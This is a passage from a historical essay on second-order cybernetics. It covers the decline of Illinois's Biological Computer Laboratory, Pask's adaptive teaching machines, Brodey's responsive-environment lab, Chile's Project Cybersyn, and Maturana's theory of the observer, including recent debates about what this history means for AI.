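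Müller reads the reviews as an example of a common problem in interdisciplinary research, where each specialist judges only the part he knows. This explanation fits the physiologist and the programmer better than the other reviewers. Umpleby, in *Revisiting Warren S. McCulloch*, instead attributes the refusal to the staff of Research Applied to National Needs, the NSF programme to which the group had applied. He says they did not know the history of cybernetics or how to continue it. He may well be right, but an official who knew all about the Macy conferences could still have wondered how the system would understand the questions.

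### What did run

The University of Illinois already had a network of public terminals called PLATO, which Donald Bitzer had developed for teaching. Students sat at a screen and worked through lessons on a shared computer. Valerie Lamont and Stuart Umpleby, who were both close to the BCL, wrote PLATO programs that let residents take part in planning their community. In 1973 Lamont published the article "New Directions for the Teaching Computer: Citizen Participation in Community Planning", which is listed in *Further Reading*, a bibliography on the laboratory and its times.

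Weston thought PLATO hopelessly small for the citizens' network. A program had 150 words of memory and little room for its own instructions. He still managed to write a lesson on electrical circuits for it. The teacher typed a short string of letters describing a network of resistors, PLATO drew the diagram and labelled each resistor, and students had to say whether two of them were in series, in parallel or neither. With these limits, a planning program could explain a local issue, offer choices its author had written beforehand, and collect the answers, but it could not discuss the issue with anybody.

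Still, the planning programs existed, unlike the $917,841 system. They treated the people whom a plan affected as part of the planning, and their makers intended them for the kind of purpose Mead had in mind in 1942. Another town with a terminal could use them in the same way, as long as an author wrote down the issue and the choices. This makes them the best candidate from the BCL's circle for a second-order procedure. But running the programs did not show that they improved planning. To show that, somebody would have needed to compare the town's decisions with what residents had wanted, or with the decisions of a town that had not consulted its residents.

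The same people got NSF money once they asked for something more modest. In the late 1970s the foundation gave Umpleby a grant to connect researchers in small fields through an existing conferencing system at the New Jersey Institute of Technology. For three years, cyberneticians and systems scientists across the United States and a few in Europe exchanged messages by computer. When the grant ended, their universities would not pay the telephone charges. One grant is weak evidence, but it suggests that the foundation did not object to cyberneticians or to networks as such.

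### The Mansfield Amendment and two officials

Umpleby, who took his doctorate with the group, blames the end of the BCL largely on the Mansfield Amendment. Hutchinson dates the amendment to 1970, and Müller to 1969 or 1970. Müller writes that it permanently changed the conditions for supporting research. The amendment, section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* (1969), became law on 19 November 1969. It barred the Defense Department from funding any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation", but it covered only funds authorised by the same Act, for the fiscal year that ended on 30 June 1970.

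Umpleby says that Congress wanted to calm campuses where students were protesting military research. Senator Mike Mansfield gave a more general reason. Physics Today reported him saying that the Defense Department would provide $311 million for university research, more than the NSF's $277 million, and that scientists should not have to depend on the military that much.

The department applied the strict rule somewhat more broadly than its text required. In *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* (1970), *Physics Today* noted that the department was also using the test to stop projects that ran on money from earlier years. The House of Representatives voted in May 1970 to drop the restriction, but in October, as *Physics Today* later reported, Congress settled on a looser one. A project now needed only "a potential relationship to a military function or operation" in the opinion of the Secretary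 of Defense. Mansfield complained that this was worse than no amendment at all, because the department would judge for itself. Congress put the looser wording into the U.S. Code in 1988.

The BCL's own list of sponsors is inconsistent with a sudden cut in funding. Günther's Air Force grant for a mathematical system of decision-making, which he used for highly abstract logic, ran until September 1970, throughout the period of the strict rule. Von Foerster's Air Force grant for the question-answering system began on 1 October 1970, within a week of the looser law, and ran for two years. Under the new wording, a willing official could surely have found a potential military use for a machine that answers questions in English. Umpleby reports that von Foerster said research on cognition was not applicable to a military mission. The main artificial intelligence laboratories, which depended on the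 same department, kept most of their money.

The amendment also did not apply to the civilian agencies that turned the BCL down. The US Office of Education had supported the laboratory's work on computer memory since 1967. In July 1970 the BCL asked it for another $139,000, and Müller's list shows the agency's support ending the following month. The NSF was also civilian, though the amendment did hurt the BCL there indirectly by sending more applicants to civilian agencies. The NSF's director, William McElroy, told Physics Today in 1970 that projects displaced by the amendment would have to compete with all the others without special treatment.

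Müller argues that the BCL lost the two officials who mattered most to its funding, Harold Wooster and Rowena Swanson, who ran the information sciences section of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. Swanson visited the projects she funded and was a friend of von Foerster's. She was planning a centre for cognitive science at the University of Georgia, with the BCL taking part. Ernst von Glasersfeld, a researcher at Georgia, remembered Wooster and Swanson telling him that his contract would continue with more money and at least one more post. On 6 January 1970, with three other people on the payroll, he learned by telegram that there had been no money since December.

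Von Glasersfeld thought that the Air Force had forced Wooster and Swanson out mainly because they were civilians. The telegram came seven weeks after the amendment became law, so the law may have played a part in closing their office, in which case Umpleby and Müller are describing two sides of the same event. Either way, the letters that Müller prints show the effect on the BCL. In July 1970 von Foerster wrote to Günther that he was in Washington nearly every second week, looking for a door he could walk out of with money, while officials walled up the old doors and everybody feared dismissal. In August the Air Force turned down Günther's next proposal. By 1972 the laboratory was asking the Air Force's directorate of electronic and solid-state sciences for $99,906 for Weston's plan for a new way of storing information, but it received nothing.

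The laboratory had lost a military sponsor before. Asaro writes that the Navy suddenly withdrew its support in 1963, although the BCL's own list shows the Navy contract ending in July 1961. This ended plans for a larger Numarete, with 70 by 70 or even 400 by 400 photocells. The laboratory carried on because the Air Force and the Public Health Service still funded it, but in 1970 it had no comparable alternative.

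### Trouble on campus

The BCL could have survived on a small budget at a university that valued it, but Illinois had reasons not to support it. In 1968 students asked von Foerster and Brün for a course on heuristics, the study of how people find and solve problems, and 70 enrolled. They ran much of it themselves and at the end published *The Whole University Catalog*, an irreverent campus guide that they sold for a dollar, giving the profits to a programme for disadvantaged students. It included a survey in which 114 people listed their interests, among them "dope", "LSD" and "finding Nirvana". A state senator investigating campus unrest summoned von Foerster to a hearing. Von Foerster later said that only tenure had saved his job, according to *Of Phantom Limbs and Foreign Bodies* (2013), an article from Open Humanities Press.

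His engineering colleagues had other complaints. William Everitt, the dean who had protected the laboratory, retired, and Weston says that the new leadership cared only about turning out strong engineering graduates. They saw a logician, a psychiatrist, a dancer and a class whose exercises looked like party games. The department tolerated this as long as the group brought in plenty of money. When the last proposal failed, Weston says, "the next day we were out." The letters show that the end came more slowly, but they support his account of the mood. When von Foerster told the head of department in 1974 that he was leaving, he heard what his wife Mai described as an audible sigh of relief.

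The BCL also had internal weaknesses. The Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana, who worked there as a guest, could not remember anything that could be called a BCL meeting. Von Foerster talked to each group and understood them all, but the groups did not all understand each other. Müller's analysis of who cited whom shows the same pattern. Nobody else was able to take over from von Foerster.

The BCL's work had also moved away from things a sponsor could use. Müller estimates that the laboratory published more immediately useful results in its early years than later, when von Foerster wrote increasingly about the theory of knowledge. None of its machines ever became a commercial product. Its interest in social problems grew along with its interest in theory, but by the time it wanted to build something for the public, it was publishing less that would persuade outsiders it could. Weston credits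 the Stanford laboratory with keeping its funding and making significant contributions for at least ten years after the BCL had "fizzled out".

Lack of funding was the immediate cause of the decline, but Müller's later article oversimplifies in calling it the only cause. The loss of Wooster and Swanson best explains why the Air Force money stopped when it did, but not why three years of applications to other agencies failed. The reviewers' doubts, the group's dependence on one man, and the gap between its theory and its plans matter more there. Müller reports that von Foerster saw the decline as a personal failure.

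### The last $16,000

Sources date the end of the BCL anywhere from 1974 to 1976 because it closed in stages. Its last grant ended in August 1974, and that summer von Foerster arranged his retirement, sorted thousands of papers and gave up his rooms. The department lent him an office to see his twelve remaining graduate students, who needed until 1976 to finish. In July 1975 Mai von Foerster wrote from California that he ought to tell people "BCL is closed, finis", and Hutchinson also dates the closure to 1975. The University of Illinois's online exhibit *Heinz von Foerster* dates both the closure and the retirement to 1976, and von Foerster remembered retiring around his sixty-fifth birthday, in November 1976.

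By the summer of 1972 von Foerster was paying the laboratory's only secretary himself. In May 1973 the last government office that had not refused him made clear that it would. A month later he and Valerie Lamont sent a 25-page proposal to POINT, a San Francisco foundation that Stewart Brand had started with the profits of his *Whole Earth Catalog*. They asked for $16,000, less than a fiftieth of what the BCL had requested from the NSF, to fund a year's work with students on a book about cybernetics. POINT agreed, and the students produced the 523-page *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*. The grant ran out on 31 August 1974.

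## 1953 to 1980: teaching machines, responsive rooms and Chile's Project Cybersyn

Gordon Pask had been building adaptive machines in England for seven years by the time he was a visiting professor at the BCL in 1960–61. He worked through System Research, a small company he had founded with Robin McKinnon-Wood. The two had met as Cambridge undergraduates, according to *The Experimental Generation* (2017), a journal issue about their circle. Unlike the BCL, the company had to find paying customers for its machines.

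### A light show that got bored

In 1953 the two men built Musicolour, which turned a musician's playing into coloured light. Filters split the sound into bands, and each band controlled some of the lights. A light came on only when its band was louder than a threshold, and the threshold changed according to what the musician had just played.

Suppose a pianist repeats a note of loudness 8 and the threshold starts at 4. After every beat, the threshold moves halfway towards the loudness of that beat. The light's brightness is the note's loudness minus the threshold. It is 4 on the first beat, then 2, 1 and 0.5, so by the fourth beat the light has almost gone out. If the pianist then rests for two beats, the threshold falls to about 2, and the same note gives a brightness of 6.

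Pask called this boredom. A pianist who kept repeating a phrase saw the lights go dull and usually tried something else, which moved the thresholds again. Pask wrote of the performer, "He trained the machine and it played a game with him," a description the computer scientist Terry Winograd quotes in his contribution to Morozov, Eno and others' *The AI We Deserve* (2024), a forum in *Boston Review*.

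Someone watching Musicolour's lights could not have said whether the pianist or the machine was responsible for a pattern, so it was a second-order system some fifteen years before the term existed. Another team could have built one from the circuit diagrams, but success meant a more absorbing performance, and the evidence for that is mostly Pask's account of what performers did. It would have been easy to test this by having ten pianists play once with the adaptive lights and once with fixed ones, and counting the repeated phrases. But Pask and McKinnon-Wood were putting on a show, and they depended on promoters and audiences. Musicolour toured theatres and dance halls until 1957 without making money.

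### The keypunch trainer

Pask's next machine, the Self-Adaptive Keyboard Instructor (SAKI), trained operators to punch figures into cards for tabulating machines. This task was duller than the previous machine's but a much better test. Offices in the 1950s employed many such operators, and training them took long hours of drill. SAKI adjusted the drill as each trainee learned.

The trainee sat at a keyboard with blank keys. A number appeared in a window, and a panel of small lamps, laid out like the keyboard, showed her which key to press. As she got faster at a key, SAKI gave her less time for it and dimmed its lamp, until she was finding the key from memory. If she slowed down or made mistakes on that key, SAKI restored the time and the light. It adjusted each key separately, so she could be typing threes quickly with no lamp while still getting a bright one for sevens.

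In a simple version of the rule, the designer decides how often the trainee succeeds by choosing how much each press changes the time allowed. Suppose a correct press cuts the time for that key by a tenth, and a mistake lengthens it by half. The trainee starts with 3 seconds for each key. After ten correct presses of the 3 key, she has about 1 second. On the 7 key she makes one mistake in every five presses, and four cuts and one extension almost cancel out (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.98), so her time stays near 3 seconds. The rule therefore pushes every key towards the pace at which she is right about four times in five. If a mistake lengthened the time by only a tenth, she would end up right slightly less than half the time, and most people would find failing that often miserable.

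SAKI adjusts difficulty much as a thermostat adjusts heat, keeping the trainee's success rate roughly steady at a level the designer sets, even as the trainee's skill rises. Cyberneticians like the example because the trainee also adapts to the machine, and no two trainees get the same lesson.

SAKI meets this history's definition of a procedure. Its inputs are key presses and their timing, its steps are explicit, and an employer can count a trainee's keystrokes and errors per hour and compare her with someone who learned in an ordinary class. Its makers reported large savings in training time. They had a machine to sell, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but customers could check them. Unlike the BCL's Numarete, SAKI was also developed beyond its first hardware. In 1982 Pask published an account of 25 years of the system, which by then ran on microprocessors.

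SAKI is much weaker evidence that second-order cybernetics served human well-being. Dubberly and Pangaro (2015), in *How cybernetics connects computing, counterculture, and design*, report Pask's distinction between an observer who specifies the purpose of a system and one who specifies his or her own purpose. SAKI's purpose came from the employer, who wanted fast and accurate operators. The trainee could influence how she learned but had no say in the goal. It was kind to keep her from boredom and despair during training, but the job she was training for was very boring.

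### Teaching it back

From the late 1960s Pask developed conversation theory, in which learners have purposes of their own, with Bernard Scott and other colleagues. He published it in two books in the mid-1970s. The theory treats learning as a conversation in which two participants, who may be people or parts of a machine, come to agree about a topic. Dubberly and Pangaro quote Scott's remark that second-order cybernetics "seeks to explain the observer to herself", which Scott says is also the goal of conversation theory.

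The theory's most useful part is its test of understanding. A correct answer is weak evidence of understanding, because the learner may have memorised it. Pask therefore asked learners to teach the topic back, explaining how it works and showing why by deriving it from other topics they had learned.

The family in the thermostat example set the dial to the middle of their votes so that nobody gains by exaggerating. A learner can repeat that sentence without understanding it, so the teacher asks her to explain it to him, and then asks what happens if a fourth person moves in. Suppose the four want 18, 20, 22 and 25. There is no single middle vote, so the family sets the dial to 21, the average of 20 and 22. A learner who has understood the idea will see that the rule no longer works, because the person who wants 22 can say 24 and move the setting to exactly 22. A learner who has only memorised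 the rule will probably say that it still works.

This too is a procedure, and it needs no machine. The teacher needs a topic and some idea of what it follows from, the steps are short, and two teachers can compare their judgements of the same explanation. Doctors and nurses now commonly ask patients to explain their treatment back to them, which they call "teach-back". It is hard to establish how much of that practice descends from Pask, since good teachers had presumably done something like it for centuries.

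Pask also wanted a machine to run the conversation, which was harder. CASTE, the Course Assembly System and Tutorial Environment of the early 1970s, showed the student a map of topics, each linked to the topics it could be derived from. The student chose a topic to aim for, and lights on the map showed what he could study next. He could explore the map freely, but the system counted a topic as understood only after he had built a working model of it on equipment connected to the map. The student therefore specified his own purpose, at least within the limits of the map.

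Pask and Scott used this kind of equipment to study how people learn. They called students who went step by step serialists, and those who wanted the whole picture first holists. In small experiments, students whose teaching matched their style learned far more than students whose teaching did not. Psychologists who later reviewed theories of learning styles found very little sound evidence that matching helps, so this finding is less secure than it looked.

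Someone had to draw the map of topics. If preparing each topic's links, two explanations and a model takes a day, a course of 50 topics takes ten working weeks. Pask's THOUGHTSTICKER, from the later 1970s, helped an expert build the map. The expert typed in topics and the links between them, and the program checked them for problems. For example, if she derived both "thermostat" and "homeostat" from only "feedback" and "limits", the program would ask her what distinguished the two. She might then add Ashby's random switch to the homeostat. The program could generate this useful question by comparing lists, without any information about what a thermostat is, but it could not detect a false link.

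Britain's Social Science Research Council and the US Army paid for much of this work. The funding came in separate contracts, and other teams had to learn Pask's private vocabulary before they could use his systems. CASTE and THOUGHTSTICKER had explicit steps, and a student's model either ran or did not, so in principle others could follow them as procedures. Few people outside Pask's circle did. Teachback takes a minute to explain, and people could use it without belonging to that circle.

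### The laboratory on Lewis Wharf

In late 1967, while Pask was living on contracts, the Environmental Ecology Lab in Boston got private funding and rented a loft at 33 Lewis Wharf, which it filled with tools, materials and two computers. Its founders were Warren Brodey, a psychiatrist who had worked in family therapy, and Avery Johnson, an heir to the Palmolive soap fortune. Their backer was Peter Oser, a great-grandson of John D. Rockefeller, according to the website of *A Sense of Rebellion*, a 2024 podcast by the technology writer Evgeny Morozov. The Environmental Ecology Lab (1969) recorded that Oser had demanded no commitment to a return on his money.

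Brodey had taken his main idea from families. In *A Cybernetic Approach to Family Therapy*, he compares a "closed" family to an automated factory that cannot respond to anything unexpected. A responsive family notices what a child is doing and changes with her. He wanted rooms, furniture and clothing to be responsive too. The group worked on a suit for dancers, a restraint blanket, and a substance they named Soft Control Material.

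*What if AI sought not to simulate or automate humans* quotes Morozov's 2024 *Financial Times* essay, which explains how this differed from a thermostat. A thermostat is built on the idea that there is a right temperature, but the group thought that people have no single right chair, film or friend, because their tastes change as they explore. When Morozov asked Brodey whether his responsive mattresses and chairs would find the ideal position for each user, Brodey replied, "There is no ideal anything, because we are constantly changing."

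Suppose an engineer builds two chairs. One records the position its owner keeps longest and returns to it whenever she sits down. The other becomes slightly less comfortable when she has kept still for twenty minutes, so she shifts and, over some weeks, finds new positions. The second chair is closer to Musicolour and to what Brodey wanted. It also has a goal, whatever Brodey might have said, because somebody decided that moving about was good for her. An engineer could test it by counting how many positions she uses in a day before and after using the chair.

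The group did not want that sort of test. The manifesto of the Environmental Ecology Lab calls the laboratory "post-industrial" and treats repeatable measurement as the standard of an earlier science. Repeatable measurement is most of what makes a method a procedure. The group had a serious reason, since a chair that changes its owner cannot be tested again on that owner as they were before. But SAKI also changed its trainees, and an employer could still compare one group of trainees with another. The lab also wanted users to make progress, which people can often measure. Sparling, a member of the lab, told Morozov that they were looking for things that would let the person in the loop "learn and progress" at whatever she was trying to do.

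Responsive rooms also drew early criticism. Brodey published an article on "soft architecture" and intelligent environments in 1967. Morozov notes that the architectural historian Sibyl Moholy-Nagy compared Brodey's intelligent systems to the Gestapo and the CIA. The comparison is exaggerated, but a room can only respond to people by collecting information about them, and Brodey's account of tenderness between family members does not settle who else may have that information.

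The active period lasted about eighteen months. According to Morozov, Oser began to doubt that the enterprise was viable as the group prepared its final presentation in 1969. The lab's document describes the work as "interrupted" that July, with a search for industry money to follow. Oser died in 1970. Johnson moved what remained to a quarry he owned in New Hampshire, where the successor group, Ecology Tool & Toy, planned mostly to make toys. In its 1971 manifesto, Ecology Tool & Toy said that the first group had enough money for any tools and materials it wanted to try, and worked under a time limit.

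That makes the laboratory an unusually clear case. The BCL's supporters could blame officials and reviewers for what it failed to build, but Brodey and Johnson had a patient private patron and no reviewers. After eighteen months they had produced films, prototypes and manifestos. Eighteen months is short, and Pask spent several years building other things before SAKI, the closest comparison. Still, it is hard to see what more money would have achieved for a group that had decided against measuring its results.

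### An economy by telex

In July 1971 Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied cybernetics to management, received a letter from Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer who was helping to run Chile's state development corporation and who later turned to office software. Salvador Allende's elected socialist government was taking over factories quickly, and the corporation had to manage them. By the end of that year the government had taken over 68 major industries. Flores asked Beer how cybernetics could help. The historian Eden Medina describes this in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) and in an article adapted from it, *Project Cybersyn*.

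Beer had spent years studying how a firm can hold together while its parts stay independent. He had also tried with Pask and others to "grow" computers out of natural systems, on the theory that some problems are too complex for anyone to describe. In Chile he had to be more practical. The national computer centre had four mainframes, all in heavy demand, and could spare him time on one. The team then found 400 telex machines (typewriters that send text over a network) that the previous government had left in storage, so the plan became one computer with a telex in each enterprise.

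Each enterprise would report a few figures every day. In *Brain of the Firm* (1972), Beer explains how to turn such figures into pure ratios, so that a cement works and a textile mill can be compared. Suppose a mill makes 60 bales a day. With its present machines and workers it could make 80, and with sensible investment it could make 100. Its productivity is 60/80, or 0.75. Its "latency", which measures the room for development, is 80/100, or 0.8. Its performance is the product of the two, 0.6. A minister who sees only the 0.6 can't tell whether the mill is badly run or short of equipment, but from the other two ratios he can see that it is some of both.

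The software, called Cyberstride, then used Bayesian statistics, which revise a probability as evidence arrives, to estimate whether an odd figure was a one-day accident, a lasting shift, or the start of a linear or exponential trend. The London office of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen wrote a temporary version while Chilean engineers worked on a permanent one.

Suppose the mill's productivity drops overnight from 0.75 to 0.60. From experience, eight in ten such drops are accidents that disappear the next day, and two are lasting. The next day's figure is 0.62. A figure that low would turn up only 5% of the time if the drop was an accident, and about half the time if it was lasting. The program multiplies 0.8 by 0.05 to get 0.04, and 0.2 by 0.5 to get 0.10. The chance of a lasting problem is now 0.10 out of 0.14, or about 71%, up from 20% the day before. With the program checking the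 figures, officials could ignore enterprises whose figures were normal and stop reading thick monthly reports.

Beer's design sent the alarm first to the enterprise, not the minister, and gave the enterprise an agreed time to fix the problem. The alarm went up a level only if the enterprise failed to do so. This rule was Beer's way of combining order with independence.

Beer had promised that the system would begin to help with decisions by March 1972, four months after he arrived. In mid-March the computer centre sent out the first results from the temporary software, as a simulation of daily practice. The permanent version took much longer to develop, because Chilean researchers had to study every nationalised enterprise, choose what to measure there, and decide what range was normal. CHECO, an economic model the government could use to try out policies, was in its early stages. The project,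 by now named Cybersyn, also included an operations room, where people could view the state of industry on wall displays and control the displays without typing. Allende visited a prototype of the room at the end of 1972.

The telex network proved useful before the rest of Cybersyn was ready. In October 1972 truck owners began a national strike intended to halt the economy. The government extended the network beyond industry and across the whole country, and used it to find out which roads were open, where its trucks were, and who needed fuel or raw materials. Beer estimated that it carried 2,000 messages a day, and remembered twenty machines running at once in the command centre.

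Medina concludes that the network helped the government to survive, which seems fair. The help came from the telex machines and the people who read the messages and acted on them, while Cyberstride's forecasts and the operations room contributed little. Any government with 400 spare telex machines and a competent staff could have done the same. The network was a good procedure with a clear check, whether the trucks arrived, but it was hardly a second-order one. When the truck drivers struck again in August 1973, the government again used the network to find out which trucks and roads were available. The network could not stop people from attacking the trucks, and by the middle of the month 20 people were dead.

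### Who would turn the dial

Because of the strike, Flores stopped believing that Cybersyn could cope with inflation, falling copper prices, black markets and the risk of violence, though he still thought it useful. The strike made Beer more ambitious. He proposed that workers should control the system, have access to the operations room, and design the models of their own factories, because nobody knew a plant better than those who worked in it. This would have made Cybersyn fully second-order, since the people whom the system observed would also have decided what it should observe. Most of it was never put into practice, and Chile had only a communications network and some statistics running.

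Opposition critics called Cybersyn a new form of surveillance that would increase the government's control. Beer replied in a February 1973 lecture that he was making "the maximum effort towards the devolution of power", and he called his systems the "people's tools". The design supports him, because it gave a factory time to correct its own faults before it alerted the ministry.

Beer replied by explaining what he intended, but the critics were asking what someone else could do with the system. If workers at the mill went on strike, its output figure would show it by the next day. Under Beer's rule, the ministry would hear nothing for the agreed time. But that time was set in a program on a computer in Santiago, and whoever controlled the computer could set it to zero without replacing any telex machines. Letting workers build the models would not have prevented this. The system was less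 dangerous than its critics thought, mainly because so little of it was working.

To hear from the public, Beer also proposed giving citizens "algedonic" meters, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. Each was a dial without numbers that its owner could turn anywhere between complete unhappiness and complete satisfaction. During a political broadcast, the settings in a neighbourhood would add up to one electrical signal, and a gauge would show the total to the speaker and the public at the same time. Citizens could respond without reading, writing, giving a reason or waiting for an election.

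The meter is a feedback device that Mead and Bateson might have recognised from the 1940s, and unlike a questionnaire, it does not limit people to answers chosen in advance. It also has defects. Suppose a hundred households are watching a minister, each dial has an internal scale from 0 to 100, and the total is 6,200. During a passage about bread prices and schools, the total falls to 5,000. The minister knows that people are unhappy, but not whether the cause is the bread, the schools or his tone of voice. If he watches the gauge for long enough, he will learn which sentences make it rise and use them more often, whether or not they are true.

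People would also learn to exaggerate. A mildly annoyed household has every reason to turn its dial to zero, as in the family's vote on the thermostat. Taking the middle setting would help less here, because the dial has no numbers and nobody can say which setting would be an honest answer for "mildly annoyed".

Adding the signals together protects people's privacy as long as nobody tampers with the line. If a technician disconnects one house and the total drops from 6,200 to 6,150, he knows that household's dial was at 50.

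The meters never got past prototypes, so all this remains a matter of argument. The plan had inputs and steps but no test. Beer could have tried it in a few villages and checked whether officials there solved more of the problems that people complained about, though conditions in Chile in 1973 left little time for such a trial.

A few days before the coup, Allende asked to have the operations room moved to the presidential palace, but it never was. Medina does not know why he asked, and suggests he may have been ready to try anything. On 11 September 1973 the armed forces bombed the palace and took power, and Allende died that afternoon.

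The coup ended Cybersyn, but it does not explain why the system was so incomplete after nearly two years. Modelling each enterprise was slow, as making CASTE's maps was, because a system that respects local knowledge needs somebody to go and collect it. Jacobin's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* (2024) calls the project "a masterful branding effort" and denies that it was a road to socialism. This is close to the truth for the operations room, and Beer himself had urged the government to use Cybersyn in its propaganda, but it is unfair to the telex operators. The most anyone can say for the larger scheme is that nobody had time to find out whether it would work.

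### Morozov's road not taken

Morozov, who has studied the Boston laboratory for more than a decade, thinks these projects show what computing could have been. He argues in the *Boston Review* forum that AI researchers took from cybernetics the idea that intelligence means pursuing goals. He says they kept it because their customers in the armed forces, the civil service and large companies, whom he calls the Efficiency Lobby, wanted goals pursued efficiently.

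Morozov takes his alternative from Hans Otto Storm, a radio engineer who died in 1941. Storm described two ways of making things. A designer starts with a purpose and looks for materials. Another kind of maker walks through a field of stones without a plan, notices one that would make a spearhead, and only then thinks of making a spear. If the spear goes wrong, he can turn it into something else. Morozov calls the ability to work this way "ecological reason" and wants technology to strengthen it in people. Storm's essay inspired the Boston group. Nicholas Negroponte, an architecture professor with connections to the group, also cited it. He founded the MIT Media Lab, which took money from corporations and the Pentagon. In Morozov's view, the playfulness then became a way to sell gadgets. He thinks the Boston group failed because it had no political programme, and that Allende's Chile, which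 put politics first, came closer to succeeding.

Morozov's account is strongest on the history of taste. Engineers chose the thermostat over the responsive chair, and that choice looks natural now only because they made it. He is also fair about today's chatbots, which have no single built-in purpose. He used one to build a language-learning program in an afternoon, after noticing by chance that three services might work together. He thinks such tools encourage Storm's kind of tinkering while making the tinkerer a paying customer.

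Winograd agreed in his reply that other directions had existed from the start, and gave Musicolour as his example. But he doubted that playfulness was the right aim. He wrote that machines lack care, and that a playful machine that does not care about anyone is no better than an efficient one. Schneier and Sanders (2024), in *Trust Issues*, defended problem-solving itself. They blamed the control of AI by a few companies, and wanted governments and civil society to build models as a public good.

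Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, made a different objection, which bears on the claim by Böhlen and Sujarwo. Tang argued that cybernetics had succeeded as the main influence on personal computing, the internet and Japan's postwar manufacturing, where W. Edwards Deming taught that assembly-line workers should understand and improve the whole process. If Tang is right, factories have used humane methods derived from cybernetics for seventy years. Deming's methods are certainly procedures, but their link to cybernetics is weak, because he took his statistics from Walter Shewhart, who invented the control chart at Bell in the 1920s, long before cybernetics had a name. Morozov called the influence debatable and the factories authoritarian.

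Ruth, a blogger who studied and later taught on Stanford's computer ethics courses, reported on a discussion there between Morozov, Tang and Winograd. In *The AI We Deserve?*, she says Morozov risks romanticising the alternatives without asking why they failed or stayed marginal. The cases partly support her. If the Efficiency Lobby had been the main obstacle, the Boston laboratory, which did not depend on it, should have left more behind. SAKI left the most, and it had an employer, a goal and an error count. A stated goal let outsiders see whether a system worked, for a small English company as much as for a military contractor.

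Morozov could answer that this only shows how well the world already suited machines like SAKI. But in his reply to critics, he called for a project outside AI rather than more playful machines like Musicolour. The project would use some of the same technologies to help people find more things meaningful, and he thinks it has to start with national plans for development without capitalism.

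## 1967 to 1991: the theory of the observer, and whether it can guide an engineer

While Pask, Brodey and Beer were building things, others around the BCL were working on a theory of the observer. It began when Margaret Mead, in an address to the new American Society for Cybernetics, made a suggestion about how to run a learned society. Sweeting's *Planning Organizations in Relation to Their Purposes* (2025) places the talk at the society's inaugural conference in 1967. Glanville's *The purpose of second-order cybernetics* places it in 1968, the year von Foerster and his co-editors published it.

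Mead had tried the idea before. In December 1955 she attended a meeting in Atlanta to found a society for general systems theory, which looks for laws that hold for systems of every kind. She proposed that the founders use the theory to work out how large their society should be and how it should grow. By her account they laughed and said, "You mean, that we should think about ourselves?" Sweeting traces the proposal to a letter that Bateson probably wrote to her in 1944 from Ceylon, where he was serving with American wartime intelligence. Bateson was planning a training programme in anthropology and worked out ratios of teachers to students and of newcomers to old members. He wanted the newcomers to arrive slowly enough not to disrupt the group's way of thinking.

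In her address, Mead asked the cyberneticians how many members they wanted, and from which groups. She asked how they would avoid growing older until young people no longer wanted to join, and suggested that they might set a date for the society to end, perhaps in ten years. She also asked how they would communicate across national and ideological lines, especially with the Soviet Union, which was a pointed question because fear of a Soviet lead had helped create the society.

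Some of her questions have ordinary answers. Suppose the society has 300 members. Their combined age rises by 300 years every year. Replacing a member of 65 with one of 30 lowers the total by 35 years, so about nine such replacements a year keep the average age steady. The society could adopt that target and check it every January. This is a procedure, and it is second-order in the sense of cybernetics applied to cybernetics, because the planners are planning for themselves.

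The members were slow to act on it. Sweeting finds the clearest response more than forty years later, under Glanville, the society's president from 2009 to 2014. He ran its conferences as conversations in which participants could change the programme as they went, and he applied the same approach to its by-laws. It is hard to tell whether the society did better work as a result.

Glanville also reports that von Foerster gave Mead both the title and the briefing for her talk. In *Understanding Understanding*, von Foerster (2003) says instead that he sent her a transcript and asked for a title, then invented "Cybernetics of Cybernetics" himself because she was away on fieldwork and he could not reach her by telegram or telephone. He was not a wholly reliable storyteller, as his tale about von Neumann and the Numarete shows. The title was his on either account, but the idea was Mead's, since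 she had put it forward in Atlanta.

Von Foerster was interested in concepts that apply to themselves. He liked to point out that a person needs a brain to write a theory of the brain, so a complete theory would have to account for its own writing. Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar who was in Mead's audience, instead heard a call for cyberneticians to take responsibility for how their systems were changing society. Sweeting thinks Mead's proposal was broader and more practical than von Foerster's later work on how individuals observe and know. That seems right, and it means the theory moved away from questions a committee could act on.

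### What a cell makes

In 1970 the BCL published "Biology of Cognition", a report of about ninety pages by Humberto Maturana, a Chilean biologist who worked there as a guest. The report starts from the premise that every observer is a living system, so a theory of knowing has to begin with what living systems do.

Unlike a car factory, which makes cars, a cell makes itself. The chemical reactions inside it build its membrane, and the membrane holds the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue. Maturana and his former student Francisco Varela later named this kind of organisation autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-making. A thermostat does not have it, because it regulates a temperature but doesn't make its own switch.

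On this account, an outside event can set off a change in an organism but cannot instruct it, because the organism's structure at that moment determines which change occurs. The same pat on the back can calm one dog and make another bite. Maturana likewise treated the nervous system as a closed network in which each state of activity leads to the next. Muscles and sense organs belong to this network, since every movement changes what the animal senses.

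Von Foerster collected evidence for this view. A nerve cell signals how strongly it has been stimulated, but not by what, which is why a person who presses on a closed eye sees light. He also estimated that people have about 100 million sensory receptors and 10,000 billion synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and concluded that they are 100,000 times more receptive to changes inside them than to changes outside. But the ratio compares numbers of parts, which is weak evidence of their influence, since a telephone exchange has many more switches than incoming lines and its calls still come from outside.

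He also cites an experiment in which a cat could open a food box with a lever only while a short tone of about 1,000 hertz was repeating. Electrodes recorded activity along the cat's auditory pathway while it learned. The pattern changed once the cat had worked out that the tone meant food, and von Foerster concluded that the cat had perceived no tone until then. The recordings support a weaker claim, that learning changes how a brain responds to a sound. The cat could learn what the tone meant only because the experimenter was already playing it.

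Maturana's best-known sentence, which von Foerster jokingly called a theorem, is "Anything said is said by an observer." Maturana also applied it to purposes. When a person says that the cat wants food, they are describing the cat, and the want is part of the description. This view is awkward for engineers, who normally begin with a purpose.

The theory developed within a very small group. Scott remembers a "First International Conference on Self-Referential Systems", which the newsletter editor Oliver Wells called in London at short notice in the early 1970s. Everyone who came, including Maturana, Pask and Scott, fitted into Wells's hotel suite. Von Foerster could not come.

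### Machines with a history

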